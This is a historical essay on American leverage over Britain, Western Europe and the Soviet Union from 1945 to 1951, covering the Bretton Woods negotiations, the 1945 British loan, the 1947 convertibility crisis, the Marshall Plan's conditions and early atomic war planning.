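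By 1949 the Americans had a much larger stockpile and a detailed plan for using it, called TROJAN, which began with atomic attacks on 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon to judge what the attacks would achieve. The committee had two members each from the army, the navy and the air force, which makes it less likely that its findings just reflected one service's interests. It reported in May 1949, three months before the Soviet test, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues).

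They expected the first attacks to have these effects:

- Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently.
- As many as 2.7 million people would die, and 4 million more would be casualties, out of 28 million in the target cities.
- Oil refining would suffer especially badly, and aviation fuel would soon run short.
- The Soviet government would not surrender or lose control of the country.
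- Most Soviet people would become more hostile to the United States and more willing to fight.
- The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

The army would weaken later as it ran out of fuel, aircraft and other supplies. How soon depended on its stocks at the start of the war, which the committee did not know.

The Soviet Union had recently survived losses of similar size. By Harrison's figures, its total output fell by 34 per cent between 1940 and 1942, when Germany occupied much of its territory, yet it went on to win. Its war dead were about ten times the number Harmon's committee expected from the bombs. The comparison is limited because the earlier losses were spread over more than a year rather than a month, and the Soviet Union had the United States as an ally and supplier. Still, it makes the committee's doubts about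 a quick surrender look reasonable.

Harmon and colleagues also assumed that every bomb would reach its target, since the Joint Chiefs had ordered a separate study of that question. If the success rate had been 48 per cent, as the air force assumed in 1945, and damage had fallen in proportion, Soviet industry would have lost only about 14 to 19 per cent of its capacity. This adjustment is crude, because planners could have sent more bombs to the most valuable targets, and Soviet air defences in 1949 differed from those the air force had imagined in 1945.

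In July 1949 the Joint Chiefs accepted most of the committee's conclusions but thought some too pessimistic. They argued that certain industries, especially oil, would lose much more than the average, and that so much destruction in so short a time would slow recovery. They considered the predictions about Soviet morale to be informed opinion on a subject that did not allow firm answers. That criticism is fair, because although the committee had studied Russian history and interviewed experts, nobody had ever dropped dozens of atomic bombs on a country.

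The committee nevertheless called the atomic attack the only means of "rapidly inflicting shock and serious damage" on the Soviet capacity for war, and it urged the government to prepare to deliver as many bombs as possible. It expected an early atomic attack to make other Allied operations much easier, with fewer deaths, but other forces had to follow up at once to gain the full benefit. After demobilisation, the United States had few such forces near the Soviet border.

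TROJAN therefore included a second phase, with more atomic and conventional bombing. If the war had lasted that long, American industry would have mattered again, since the United States produced about three times as much as the Soviet Union and could rebuild its army and fleet. But by then the Soviet army might already have been in Paris. In 1949 the United States could promise its European allies that the Soviet Union would suffer heavy losses if it invaded, but it could not promise to keep the invaders out.

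## What did American money obtain from Britain?

The United States used its money to obtain two large concessions from Britain. In 1944 Britain accepted an international monetary fund based mostly on an American design. In December 1945, in return for a loan, it promised that foreigners could soon exchange the pounds they earned for dollars. The fund has lasted, but Britain kept the promise for only thirty-seven days in the summer of 1947 and used up $600 million of the loan doing so. Washington also wanted Britain to abolish imperial preference, but Britain never agreed to do so.

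### Two plans for the world's money

In April 1943 the British and American governments published rival plans for a post-war monetary system. Keynes had written the British plan, and Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury's chief international economist, had written the American one. Both men wanted stable exchange rates and fewer controls on foreign payments, and both proposed an institution to help countries short of foreign currency. *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization* (Riddle, 1943) compares the British plan with a revised American draft from that August.

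Keynes proposed a Clearing Union in which every country would have an account in a new unit, the bancor. If a British firm bought American machines, the Union would debit Britain and credit the United States. The Union could not run out of money, because one country's overdraft would always be another country's deposit. White proposed a Stabilization Fund with a fixed pool of gold, currencies and government securities. A country could buy dollars from the pool with its own currency, but if the dollars ran out, the Fund would have to borrow more or ration them.

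Everyone expected the United States to be the main creditor after the war, so the choice of plan would decide how much it might have to lend. Keynes also wanted to charge large creditors as well as large debtors. Each country would have a *quota*, which set how much it could borrow and how many votes it had. It would pay 1 per cent a year on the part of its balance above a quarter of its quota, and another 1 per cent on the part above half. On Keynes's formula the American quota would have been about $4.2 billion, so a credit balance of $10 billion would have cost the United States nearly $170 million a year. Riddle found it hard to imagine any likely creditor agreeing to this.

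The Bank of England's *Bretton Woods* (1949), a chapter of its internal war history, records Keynes's reasons. He argued that if a country with a fifth of the world's economy loses gold, the loss presses on it four times as hard as the gain presses on the rest of the world, which is four times as large. This argument is weak when applied to the United States, which produced about a third of the world's output and would have felt an inflow of gold more than other countries felt the outflow. His better argument was that a debtor must eventually cut its spending or devalue, while a creditor can choose to do nothing.

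The plans also differed over gold and votes. Under Keynes's plan, a country could exchange gold for bancor but not bancor for gold, and a simple majority could presumably change the bancor's value in gold. White's plan required 85 per cent of the votes for such a change, which suited the United States because it owned most of the gold. According to The Spectator (1943), White's first draft would have given the United States 25 per cent of the votes, enough to veto major decisions, which needed 80 per cent.

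### What each side got at Bretton Woods

Delegates from 44 countries settled the design of the International Monetary Fund in July 1944. The New Zealand Government's *United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference* (1944), its delegation's report to parliament, gives the agreed quotas and votes.

| | Keynes's union | White's fund | Agreed in 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total quotas | about $30 billion | at least $5 billion | $8.8 billion |
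| Most the United States had to provide | about $26 billion | its quota, perhaps $2 billion | its quota, $2.75 billion |
| Yearly charge on large creditors | 1–2% | none | none |
| Unit for currency values | bancor | unitas | gold or the dollar |
| American votes | 14% | 25%, later at most 20% | 28% |
| British Empire's votes | 35% | under 20% | 25% |

*Sources: Riddle; The Spectator; New Zealand Government; calculations from their figures.*

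The United States won on all the points in the table. Its liability was about a tenth of what Keynes's plan could have required, and it received a larger share of the votes than White's own drafts had allowed. Britain had 13.4 per cent of the votes, less than half the American share. The whole Empire had nearly as many votes as the United States, but Britain could not rely on India and the Dominions to vote with it.

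Britain gained some freedom of action:

- It could change its exchange rate by up to 10 per cent without the Fund's approval. Keynes's own plan would have allowed only 5 per cent, once, and only to a country already well overdrawn.
- The Fund could not reject a further change because it disliked a member's social or political policies.
- Members could keep restrictions on foreign payments for a transitional period after the war.
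- If the Fund ran short of a currency, it could declare the currency scarce and ration it, and members could then restrict their purchases from that country.

Everyone understood that the scarce currency would be the dollar. Ghizoni's *Creation of the Bretton Woods System* describes the scarce-currency clause as a concession to Keynes. But the American draft of August 1943 already said that the Fund would share out a scarce currency fairly, so Washington had offered part of this a year before the conference. The Fund never declared the dollar scarce, even in 1947, when the American export surplus in a single quarter exceeded the American quota.

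The Fund's small size also made Britain more dependent on a separate American loan. Keynes's formula would have given Britain an overdraft limit of about $4.8 billion, and it could have used half of that before the Union could require it to devalue or hand over reserves. Under the Bretton Woods agreement, its limit was $1.3 billion, and it could normally draw no more than $325 million a year. Under both plans, other institutions were to pay for reconstruction. Riddle doubted that anyone could keep reconstruction lending separate, since a country rebuilding its factories would need foreign currency whatever the official reason for lending it.

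### Was it gold, future loans or Lend-Lease?

The prospect of American loans explains most of the United States' success in the talks. *The Political Economy of the Bretton Woods Agreements* (Frieden 2019) finds that the United States argued as a future lender and Britain as a future borrower. Britain wanted easy credit with few conditions, while the United States wanted to limit its lending and supervise the borrowers. Neither country's plan could work without American goods and dollars. If the talks had failed, the United States could still have lent to whomever it chose, but Britain's clearing union would have had no large creditor.

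Gold mattered less directly, and probably more to the dollar's position in the system than to the quotas. In a passage quoted in *The Governance* (2024), the Treasury economist Raymond Mikesell recalls that White asked him to devise a formula for quotas based on gold and dollar holdings, national income and trade. But the United States received only 31 per cent of the quotas, close to its share of world output and about half its share of the world's gold. *The Governance* also reports a common view that politics determined the quotas of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China.

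Lend-Lease gave the United States a right to the talks, because Britain had promised in Article VII of the Lend-Lease agreement of February 1942 to discuss trade and finance with it after receiving its aid. The joint *Statement Made in Washington by the President of the United States* (1945) cited that article when the loan talks ended. But the British Treasury and the Bank of England had begun discussing Keynes's proposals in 1941, before Britain signed the agreement. Britain already wanted a new monetary system, so American pressure does more to explain the form the system took than why it was created.

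### Britain's position after the war

Britain had paid for much of its war in India, Egypt and elsewhere with pounds that the recipients held in London and could not freely convert into dollars. Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that these and similar debts came to just over £3,500 million at the end of June 1945 (Hansard, 1945). That was about $14 billion, nearly six times Britain's gold and dollar reserves at the end of the year. In August 1938 Britain's short-term foreign debts had been £760 million (Hansard, 1946).

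British exports fell to about a third of their pre-war volume by 1944 because factories and workers had switched to war production. Lend-Lease covered the gap until August 1945. Britain could delay paying the holders of old pounds, but it needed dollars to buy food and cotton from American suppliers. Keynes warned in August that Britain would face extreme austerity without a loan. The diplomatic correspondent of *The Times*, quoted in The Press' *U.S. Credits to Britain* (1945), agreed in December.

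### What Keynes asked for and what he got

An internal account by the Federal Reserve, which took part in the talks, describes the bargaining over money:

1. Britain hoped for $5 billion to $6 billion as a gift, or as an interest-free loan repayable over 50 years.
2. The Americans offered a loan of $3.5 billion to $4 billion at 2 per cent, which was what borrowing cost their own government.
3. Britain proposed $5 billion, of which $2 billion would be a gift. It said that it could not afford to repay more than $100 million a year.
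4. The Americans refused, because this would cost them as much as lending the whole $5 billion without interest.
5. Britain accepted the American terms but asked for $4.5 billion, including $500 million to settle its remaining Lend-Lease obligations.

The State Department would have accepted that total of $4.5 billion, but with $650 million of it for the settlement and only $3.85 billion in new money. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve wanted to lend only $3.5 billion. Truman and two of his cabinet secretaries settled on $3.75 billion, which brought the total with the settlement to $4.4 billion. The State Department cared most about British promises on trade and payments and was willing to lend generously to get them. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve wanted the same promises for a smaller loan.

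The UK Foreign Office's *Financial Agreement* (1946) required Britain to repay the $3.75 billion in 50 yearly instalments at 2 per cent interest, starting at the end of 1951. Britain could ask to skip the interest in a year when its foreign earnings were low and its reserves needed protection. In return for the money, Britain had to make pounds from current trade convertible within a year of the agreement taking effect on 15 July 1946.

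Part of this promise was only a small concession for Britain. In the autumn of 1945, its negotiators had offered to free the current earnings of the *sterling area* (the mostly Empire countries that kept their reserves in pounds) by the end of 1946 if Britain received enough aid. US State Department papers show that the American finance committee then asked Britain to extend the offer to all countries and bring the date forward to 30 June 1946. Congress did not approve the loan until July 1946, so the final deadline was later than the one Britain had proposed.

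The harder concession concerned countries outside the sterling area. Britain intended to free their earnings as soon as it could, but it did not want to commit to a date and still hoped to use the controls in bargaining with those countries. The Americans replied that Congress would never approve a loan without this commitment. Britain protested until the morning of the announcement, then gave in and surrendered much of the transitional period it had won at Bretton Woods.

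| What Washington wanted | What Britain would probably have done anyway | What Britain promised |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible earnings for the sterling area | Agreed, with enough aid, by the end of 1946 | Convertibility by July 1947 |
| Convertible earnings for other countries | Moved towards it, without a deadline | Convertibility by July 1947 |
| Limits on repaying old sterling debts | Tried to cancel or postpone much of the debt | To try to reach settlements, with no fixed limit |
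| An end to imperial preference | Joined talks on trade | To join talks on trade |

*Sources: Federal Reserve; US State Department; UK Foreign Office; Hansard's *Anglo-American Financial and Economic*.*

The loan agreement banned discrimination against American goods in import quotas, but it did not mention preferential tariffs. The Commons dealt with trade separately in the motion approving the loan, welcoming American proposals for an international trade organisation but agreeing only to discuss them. Imperial preference also survived the 1947 trade talks, though Britain reduced some preferences.

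The same motion also covered the Lend-Lease settlement and British membership of the Fund and the World Bank. The governments at Bretton Woods had not committed themselves to join, so the loan also helped to secure British ratification of the agreement Keynes and White had negotiated the year before. An MP who disliked the Fund had to consider how rejecting the whole package would affect imports.

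### How much were the easy terms worth?

A loan below the market rate of interest contains a gift, equal to the amount lent minus the present value of the repayments. Suppose that Britain received the whole $3.75 billion at the end of 1946 and repaid it on schedule. It would pay $119.3 million a year from the end of 1951 to the end of 2000. If *r* is the interest rate it would otherwise have paid, then:

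*present value = 119.3 × (1 − (1 + r)^−50) ÷ r ÷ (1 + r)^4*

The last division is there because the agreement charged no interest before 1951.

| Alternative interest rate | Value of repayments | Gift | Gift as share of loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, the American government's cost | $3.46 billion | $0.29 billion | 8% |
| 2⅜%, considered for part of the credit | $3.16 billion | $0.59 billion | 16% |
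| 3% | $2.73 billion | $1.02 billion | 27% |
| 4% | $2.19 billion | $1.56 billion | 42% |
| 5% | $1.79 billion | $1.96 billion | 52% |

*Calculated from the loan agreement. Excludes the $650 million settlement.*

The market rate is unknown, because no private lender was offering Britain billions of dollars. If 4 per cent is a fair guess, about two fifths of the loan was a gift. By the same method, the British proposal of $5 billion and a $5 billion loan without interest would each have contained a gift of about $3.2 billion, so the Americans were right that the two were nearly equivalent.

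The interest-free years lowered the effective rate to about 1.7 per cent. Britain made its last payment in December 2006, six years later than originally scheduled.

The calculation leaves out the loan's greatest benefit, a supply of scarce dollars. Britain's willingness to accept the conditions is therefore better evidence of its need for dollars than of the subsidy's value.

### Thirty-seven days in 1947

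Naef (2022), in *Sterling's Post-War Role and Lessons from the 1947 Convertibility Crisis*, uses the Bank of England's daily ledgers to trace the crisis. Sterling became convertible on 15 July 1947, and Britain drew $150 million of the loan that day, $300 million on 26 July and $150 million on 12 August. That money soon ran out, and the Bank had to sell about $100 million of gold in two days. Britain suspended convertibility on 20 August, after spending roughly $700 million. Naef also repeats an older estimate of $1 billion lost within a month, but the loan drawings and gold sales do not account for that much.

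Evidence from the time does not clearly support the many accounts that blame convertibility for the whole loss. Two weeks after it began, Dalton told the Commons that the drain on the reserves had not substantially changed (Hansard, 1947). Britain had already made pounds convertible for several countries that year. But a table Dalton gave Parliament in November shows that countries with such arrangements exchanged about £49 million for dollars in the first six months of 1947 and £76 million between 1 July and 20 August, more than five times as much per day (Hansard, 1947). Argentina and the Belgian monetary area accounted for three quarters of the £76 million.

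The £76 million was worth about $305 million, less than half of what Britain spent. The table leaves out some countries, including Canada and France, so the effect of convertibility may have been larger. But much of the remaining drain probably came from ordinary purchases of American goods, which Britain and the sterling area would have made anyway. Convertibility sped up an existing dollar shortage, and it let countries such as Belgium pass part of their shortage on to Britain.

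The plan to restore convertibility was risky from the start because dollars were scarce everywhere. Britain had to convert the old sterling balances only if it released them, but converting foreigners' new sterling earnings was enough to exhaust the money. Naef cites the economic historian Barry Eichengreen, who calls restoring convertibility in such circumstances the "height of recklessness".

The suspension also tested how much power the United States still had as lender. A Federal Reserve official recorded the negotiations in a secret note (Knapp 1947). On 17 August the British Cabinet decided to suspend convertibility the next day and to inform Washington without consulting it. The US Treasury Secretary, John Snyder, persuaded Britain to wait while the two sides drafted letters that would make the suspension look compatible with the loan agreement. The Americans then demanded that Britain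 temporarily stop drawing on the rest of the loan. Some of them feared that Britain would repudiate the agreement instead, but it accepted the demand.

Washington could thus still obtain a pause in its own payments to Britain, but it could not get Britain to keep the pound convertible. By then Britain had spent much of the loan and begun to lose its own gold, so doing so would have cost more than the rest of the loan was worth. The Americans also agreed to interpret the ban on discriminatory import quotas liberally. American Foreign Relations' *International Monetary Fund and World Bank* calls the crisis a major reason why Washington turned to direct aid for Europe and tolerated widespread discrimination against American goods. Britain did not restore general convertibility until December 1958.

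### How coercive were the terms?

Historians disagree about how hard the United States pressed Britain. Naef writes that it "forced" convertibility on Britain. Frieden accepts that the Americans had most of the bargaining power at Bretton Woods but thinks it an exaggeration to say that they imposed the system. *What's the Context?*, by government historians, calls the loan's terms "not ungenerous", though hard for Britain to accept. Robert Skidelsky's biography of Keynes portrays him as fighting the United States to preserve Britain as a great power.

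Bitsen's *Engineering of Global Monetary Orders* describes a similar dispute about Bretton Woods. Richard Gardner attributes the outcome to American financial power, whereas John Ikenberry emphasises ideas that Keynes and White shared. Bitsen also contrasts Benn Steil's account of a single origin for the system with Eric Helleiner's account of many. Steil blames Keynes, and also argues that the American Treasury was determined to end Britain's role as a financial rival.

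Steil's view of the Treasury has some support. Henry Morgenthau, Treasury Secretary during the Bretton Woods conference, later told Truman that he had wanted to move the world's financial centre "from London and Wall Street to the United States Treasury", according to PBS's *Would a New Bretton Woods Save*. But this ambition was also directed against New York's bankers, who led the American opposition to the Fund.

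Writers disagree partly because they compare the loan with different things. Britain was much better off than it would have been without the loan, so on that comparison Washington offered a hard bargain and Britain took it. Keynes and many others in London compared the loan with a fair division of the war's costs. Britain had fought for longer and run up debts to do so, and by that standard repaying the Americans with interest was unjust. In December 1945 Keynes told the House of Lords that Americans had never accepted "any literal principle of equal sacrifice", and then asked whether the British had either.

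The record of the talks suggests that Britain had more freedom to refuse some American demands than others. It gave in on convertibility at the last minute, under protest, because the Americans would not sign without it. But it refused to let them cap its payments on old sterling debts, calling a cap unconstitutional, and the Americans dropped the demand. The Federal Reserve had wanted to press harder, but the other departments outvoted it. The State Department cared more about opening markets than about protecting repayment of the loan, so Britain could refuse the cap and still get the loan.

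## What did American aid obtain from Western Europe?

Between 1948 and 1951 the United States gave sixteen countries about $13.3 billion under the Marshall Plan. It wanted them to accept a revived West Germany, trade more freely with one another and eventually merge their markets. By the end of 1950 there was a West German state and a European payments union, but no customs union. The United States also pressed the Netherlands to give up Indonesia, and historians disagree about how much American aid influenced the Dutch withdrawal.

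### How the aid worked

In June 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall offered help if the Europeans would first agree on a plan. Sixteen governments met in Paris that summer, but the Soviet Union refused to take part. The sixteen expected a deficit of about $29 billion with the dollar countries over four years and asked the United States for $19 billion. The State Department feared that their plan would be little more than a shopping list. It therefore set six conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan*, including production targets, stable currencies, lower trade barriers and a permanent joint organisation. The Europeans put all six into their final report, but this committed them to very little until they were asked for a particular tariff cut.

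Congress voted the money one year at a time, so every recipient had to worry about the next vote. The *Foreign Assistance Act 1948* (U.S. Congress, 1948) set up the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA) to run the programme. Each recipient had to sign an agreement with the United States. According to Hansard (1948), the governments negotiated a common text to save time.

Most of the aid was a gift of goods. *The Marshall Plan, 1948–1951* explains that Washington kept loans to a minimum because the borrowers would have had trouble finding dollars to repay them. A French order for American wheat would have gone roughly like this:

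1. The French government asked the ECA for $1 million worth of wheat.
2. The ECA approved the request and paid the American supplier in dollars.
3. French millers bought the wheat with francs.
4. The French government put francs worth $1 million into a special account, the *counterpart fund*.
5. It could spend 95 per cent of those francs in France, with the ECA's consent. The other 5 per cent was for American use.

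The same gift could pay for wheat and then for part of a power station. It also gave American officials two things to withhold, the wheat and the francs. Withholding the francs was much easier to threaten, because it only delayed a project or left a budget short, while stopping the wheat would have made people hungry.

Joint planning was mostly an argument over how to divide the aid. For 1949–50 the recipients requested about $5 billion but expected Congress to provide $3.7 billion. Britain had raised its request from $900 million to more than $1.5 billion, and Time's *The Big Knife* reports that a working party of the recipients proposed to give it $840 million. This arrangement suited Washington because the Europeans blamed one another for the cuts.

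### Did the money or the conditions matter?

The programme cost a little over 1 per cent of American GDP from 1948 to 1951. Swaminomics' *Marshall Plan* puts all American aid in those years at an average of 1.5 per cent of national product, peaking at about 3 per cent in 1948. Britain received about $3.2 billion, France $2.7 billion, Italy $1.5 billion, West Germany $1.4 billion and the Netherlands $1.1 billion. These five countries received three quarters of the total. The Dutch received over $100 per person, nearly four times as much as the West Germans.

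The economists J. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen argue that American aid was too small for the investment it financed to explain Europe's recovery. The aid averaged about 2.5 per cent of the recipients' combined national income, and even at its height it could have paid for no more than a fifth of their investment. Much of it was food and fuel, but if every dollar had gone into extra investment, four years of aid would have added capital worth 10 per cent of one year's income. If that capital earned 20 per cent a year, output at the end would have been 2 per cent higher, which adds about half a percentage point to yearly growth. Western Europe was growing several times faster than that. West Germany received a modest share of the aid, yet it grew faster than any of the countries that received the most.

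DeLong and Eichengreen think the conditions attached to the aid did more. They call the Plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme, a term for lending or aid in return for economic reforms. They argue that the aid made it easier for governments to balance budgets, free prices and open trade, because with more to share out, workers, employers and taxpayers had less to lose. The counterpart funds gave the ECA a say in the details. In 1948, for example, it held back French funds until a new government committed to controlling the budget.

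The historian Alan Milward argued in 1984 that recovery was already under way and that the United States could not rebuild Europe to its own design. Production figures support his first point. *Conceptualizing the Marshall Plan* (2014) reports that by the spring of 1946 industrial output had reached about 90 per cent of its pre-war level in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, and had passed that level in Britain and Norway. It also calls this recovery fragile and describes a relapse in early 1947. But much of Western Europe's industrial shortfall that year was in Germany, where the western zones produced only about a third as much as in 1938. Elsewhere the pressing problem was the dollar shortage, which rapid rebuilding made worse because it required more American machinery.

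Milward and the two economists agree that the aid did not finance the boom. They disagree about how much it changed government policy, and the evidence varies by country. Italy began its severe monetary stabilisation in 1947, before any Marshall aid arrived, so the aid's conditions can hardly have caused it. In West Germany the occupying powers carried out the 1948 currency reform themselves, so they did not need to buy anyone's consent. The conditions are more likely to have restrained the French budget, though some French ministers also wanted restraint and could use the Americans as an excuse. I find the argument that aid changed policy plausible but hard to measure, while the effects of particular American demands are easier to judge.

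### A revived West Germany

Washington wanted German mines and factories working again, and from 1948 it also wanted a West German government. France would not have agreed to this on its own. It had tried to separate the Ruhr from Germany, and its plan for economic modernisation relied on German coal and coke. But at a conference in London in the first half of 1948, France accepted a West German state in return for an international authority that would divide the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between German and foreign users. The French parliament approved the bargain by a very small majority.

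It is less clear that aid persuaded France to cooperate. The Ruhr lay in the British zone, which Britain and the United States had merged economically with the American zone in January 1947. The two countries could raise German output and set up a government in the merged zones without France, which would then have had no say over the Ruhr. France therefore had reason to join them even without any threat to its aid.

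Aid probably made Germany's revival easier for its neighbours to accept. *Germany and the Political Economy of the Marshall Plan, 1947-52* presents the Plan as a way of reassuring them. American supplies reduced France's need to take what it could from Germany. American troops were also staying, which mattered a great deal to a country that Germany had invaded three times in seventy years.

### The payments union

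Western European countries traded with one another under about two hundred agreements between pairs of countries. Each pair tried to balance its trade and allowed a little credit for temporary gaps. A country that had used up its credit often had to pay in gold or dollars, so it tended to stop buying instead. France stopped importing from Belgium altogether in late 1947, and Sweden did the same the next March.

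The obvious remedy was to cancel debts against one another. Oatley (2001), in *Multilateralizing Trade and Payments in Postwar Europe*, gives an example:

- Britain owes Italy $6 million.
- Italy owes Belgium $6 million.
- Britain owes Belgium $5 million.

The debts total $17 million. If Italy transfers its claim on Britain to Belgium, Italy owes nothing and Britain owes Belgium $11 million. The three countries then have $6 million of credit free for more trade.

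In 1948 officials estimated that full clearing could cancel $279 million of the $762 million that European countries owed one another, but the first attempt cancelled only $1.7 million. Governments had insisted on a veto over any clearing that might change the amount of gold or dollars they paid or received. Only five joined the scheme in full, and eight others reserved the right to refuse even clearings that increased no country's debt to another. Belgium, which sold more to its neighbours than it bought, wanted them to pay in gold or dollars that it could spend in America. Britain, a debtor, wanted credit so that it could save its dollars for American goods. Reserves were so low that neither would let a central body decide. In 1951 reserves still covered only about three months of imports on average, compared with almost fourteen before the war.

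Throughout 1948 and 1949, American officials pressed Western European governments to clear their payments with one another multilaterally. Oatley reports that over the three years to June 1950, the recipients of aid cleared about 4 per cent of what a full system would have. They had been receiving Marshall aid for two of those years, so we know unusually well that they would have done little without a further inducement.

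The United States then offered capital for a payments union. *Orchestrating Europe* gives the sum as $350 million, less than 3 per cent of all Marshall aid. The European Payments Union began working in September 1950. It combined each member's debts and claims into a single balance with the union, which the member settled partly in gold or dollars and partly on credit. The American money covered the risk that the union would pay out more gold to creditors than it collected from debtors. In effect, the union was a small European version of the clearing union that Keynes had proposed and the United States had rejected.

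The British took some persuading. CVCE's *The European Payments Union* includes a March 1950 cartoon in which Bevin and his colleague Hugh Gaitskell hesitate while Paul Hoffman, the head of the ECA, urges them on. But the union worked, and by 1954 Western European governments had removed quotas from 80 per cent of their trade with one another. *Between union and unity* (2009) calls it the Plan's greatest triumph.

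It is also the clearest concession that American money obtained from these governments as a group. The money worked because it addressed what they feared, which two years of general aid had not done. Other conditions had also changed, since Britain had devalued the pound in September 1949 and its trade had improved. Washington made a concession too by letting members continue to discriminate against American goods, which it had tried to stop Britain from doing in the 1945 loan negotiations.

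### No customs union

American officials hoped Western Europe would form a customs union, whose members would abolish tariffs among themselves and charge a common tariff on imports from outside. In October 1949 Hoffman publicly called for a single large market. The Europeans had been studying a customs union since 1947, but they still had no general one when the aid programme ended.

Britain was the main obstacle to a customs union. It traded heavily with the Commonwealth and did not want to give up its preferential tariffs there for access to a continental market that was still poor. French industry feared German competition, and even a customs union between France and Italy failed after the two governments had signed a treaty. Six countries did agree on a customs union in 1957, but without Britain and six years after Marshall aid had ended, so the aid probably provided no more than some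 early encouragement.

The payments union had cost the Americans $350 million because governments feared losing gold, which the United States could replace. A customs union threatened farms, factories and Commonwealth ties, and no fund of a similar size would have made up for losing them. Washington could have forced a customs union through only by cutting off Britain, its most important ally.

### The Netherlands and Indonesia

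Nationalists declared Indonesia independent of the Netherlands in August 1945. The Dutch attacked the new republic in July 1947 and again in December 1948, when they captured its leaders. The United States responded to the second attack by suspending Marshall aid to Indonesia, which it allocated separately from aid to the Netherlands. Papers Past's *Marshall Aid Halted* reported that the Dutch could still buy the goods with dollars.

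The suspension cost the Dutch little. Pierre van der Eng argues in *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49* (1988) that neither the offer of aid in 1947 nor the apparent threat to it in December 1948 kept the Dutch from attacking. According to a summary of the article by the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre, the ECA had already authorised $61 million of Indonesia's $64 million, and deliveries continued. Aid to the Netherlands itself was more than fifteen times as large, and the United States did not suspend it.

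The pressure increased in 1949. Senator Owen Brewster proposed an amendment to end Marshall aid to the Netherlands, and on 5 March an American envoy told the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, to expect no American weapons until the Indonesian question was settled. In a telegram that month, Acheson (1949) wanted his diplomats to avoid using this condition as "direct leverage". But the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949) records that on 31 March Acheson told Stikker that American anger over Indonesia "gravely jeopardizes" Marshall aid to the Netherlands. He said that the administration opposed Brewster's amendment, but that there was no chance of Congress paying for Dutch arms without a settlement. When the Dutch ambassador asked for conditions that applied to everyone, Acheson answered that these were "hard political facts".

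Stikker replied that his government might reconsider signing the North Atlantic Treaty. The ceremony was four days away, and before leaving he asked whether to give his speech there in English or in Dutch. Wiebes and Zeeman (1985), in *Stikker, Indonesië en het Noordatlantisch verdrag*, find that earlier in March he had seriously considered refusing to sign, but that he no longer meant the threat. They also describe how Acheson got the other Western European ministers to drop their demand that the Netherlands receive arms on equal terms. Talks with the Indonesians began on 14 April, and the Dutch transferred sovereignty to Indonesia in December.

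Many accounts treat this as a threat that worked. USINDO (2011), a summary of a talk, says that the threat to Marshall aid produced the final decision. Van der Eng instead calls the aid a catalyst and gives more weight to pressure from the United Nations and to a change of mind about Dutch interests. Hans Hirschfeld, who ran the Dutch side of the aid programme, argued that an independent Indonesia could protect Dutch business as well as a colony had. He sent ministers a memorandum on the subject on 1 February 1949, more than a month before the threat over arms.

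Van der Eng's evidence is strong for 1947 and 1948, but the Dutch had not yet faced a real threat to their own aid, so their defiance in those years is a poor guide to how they would respond to Acheson in March 1949. But when the threat came, the war was going badly and some Dutch officials already wanted a settlement. American pressure probably brought the settlement forward and limited what the Dutch could hold out for, though it is doubtful that they would have stayed much longer without it.

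### Pressure on weak governments

Acheson could threaten the Dutch partly because Congress seemed ready to carry out the threat. Threatening France and Italy was much harder, because both had large Communist parties and Washington feared that more hunger and unemployment would bring those parties to power. In December 1947, before the main programme existed, Congress approved $522 million to get France, Italy and Austria through the winter. A French minister who refused an American demand in those months could be fairly confident that the food would keep coming, because stopping it might have brought the Communists to power, which the aid was meant to prevent.

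The threat to withhold aid was believable only if the Communists had already won. Before the Italian election of April 1948, Marshall said publicly that a Communist government would get no aid. The Christian Democrats won easily, but the Church and secret American funding also helped them, and nobody knows how many votes the warning changed.

Many European governments also wanted the Americans in Europe. Lundestad (1986) argues in *Empire by Invitation* that American influence grew more strikingly after the war than Soviet influence did, and that Western Europeans had asked for much of it. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, and his French counterpart took up Marshall's offer of aid within weeks, and Bevin then worked to obtain an American military commitment. Agreement with Washington is poor evidence of American leverage in cases where governments already wanted the same thing.

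Western European governments had invited the Americans to supply dollars and protection, but they resisted many of the demands that came with them. Bevin wanted American troops in Europe but did not want a customs union. The Dutch wanted American weapons and a free hand in Indonesia, and their request for weapons gave Acheson leverage because he could refuse it.

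## What did the bomb and withheld credit obtain from the Soviet Union?

The United States obtained few concessions from the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, and none that historians can clearly attribute to the bomb or to a withheld loan. Washington wanted Stalin to loosen his hold on Eastern Europe, withdraw his troops from Iran, accept international control of atomic energy and end the blockade of Berlin. He left Iran and ended the blockade, but other pressures explain both decisions better. Even if the bomb won no concessions, it may have helped to discourage a Soviet attack on Western Europe.

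### Hiroshima and the London meeting

In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), the historian Gar Alperovitz argued that American leaders did not need the bomb to defeat Japan and used it largely to strengthen their hand against Stalin. According to Gill's *Cold War Origins*, a review in the *New Left Review*, Alperovitz thought that American diplomacy became firmer after Hiroshima and that the Soviet Union was more willing to yield for a few weeks.

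Many critics accept that Truman had the Soviet Union in mind but deny that this was his main reason for dropping the bomb. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* follows the historian Barton Bernstein in holding that Truman's main purpose was to make Japan surrender. His belief that the bomb would help him with Stalin was secondary, but it confirmed his decision. Stalin regarded the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union, and on 20 August he turned a small atomic project into a crash programme.

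Whether Truman meant to pressure Stalin is a separate question from whether the pressure worked. The early example that best supports Alperovitz is Bulgaria, where the Communist-led government was about to hold an election on its own terms in late August 1945. It postponed the vote after American and British protests, with Soviet approval. This was less than three weeks after Hiroshima, so the bomb may have played a part. But Stalin had conceded only a three-month delay. The government held the election in November, the opposition boycotted it, and the Communists and their partners won easily.

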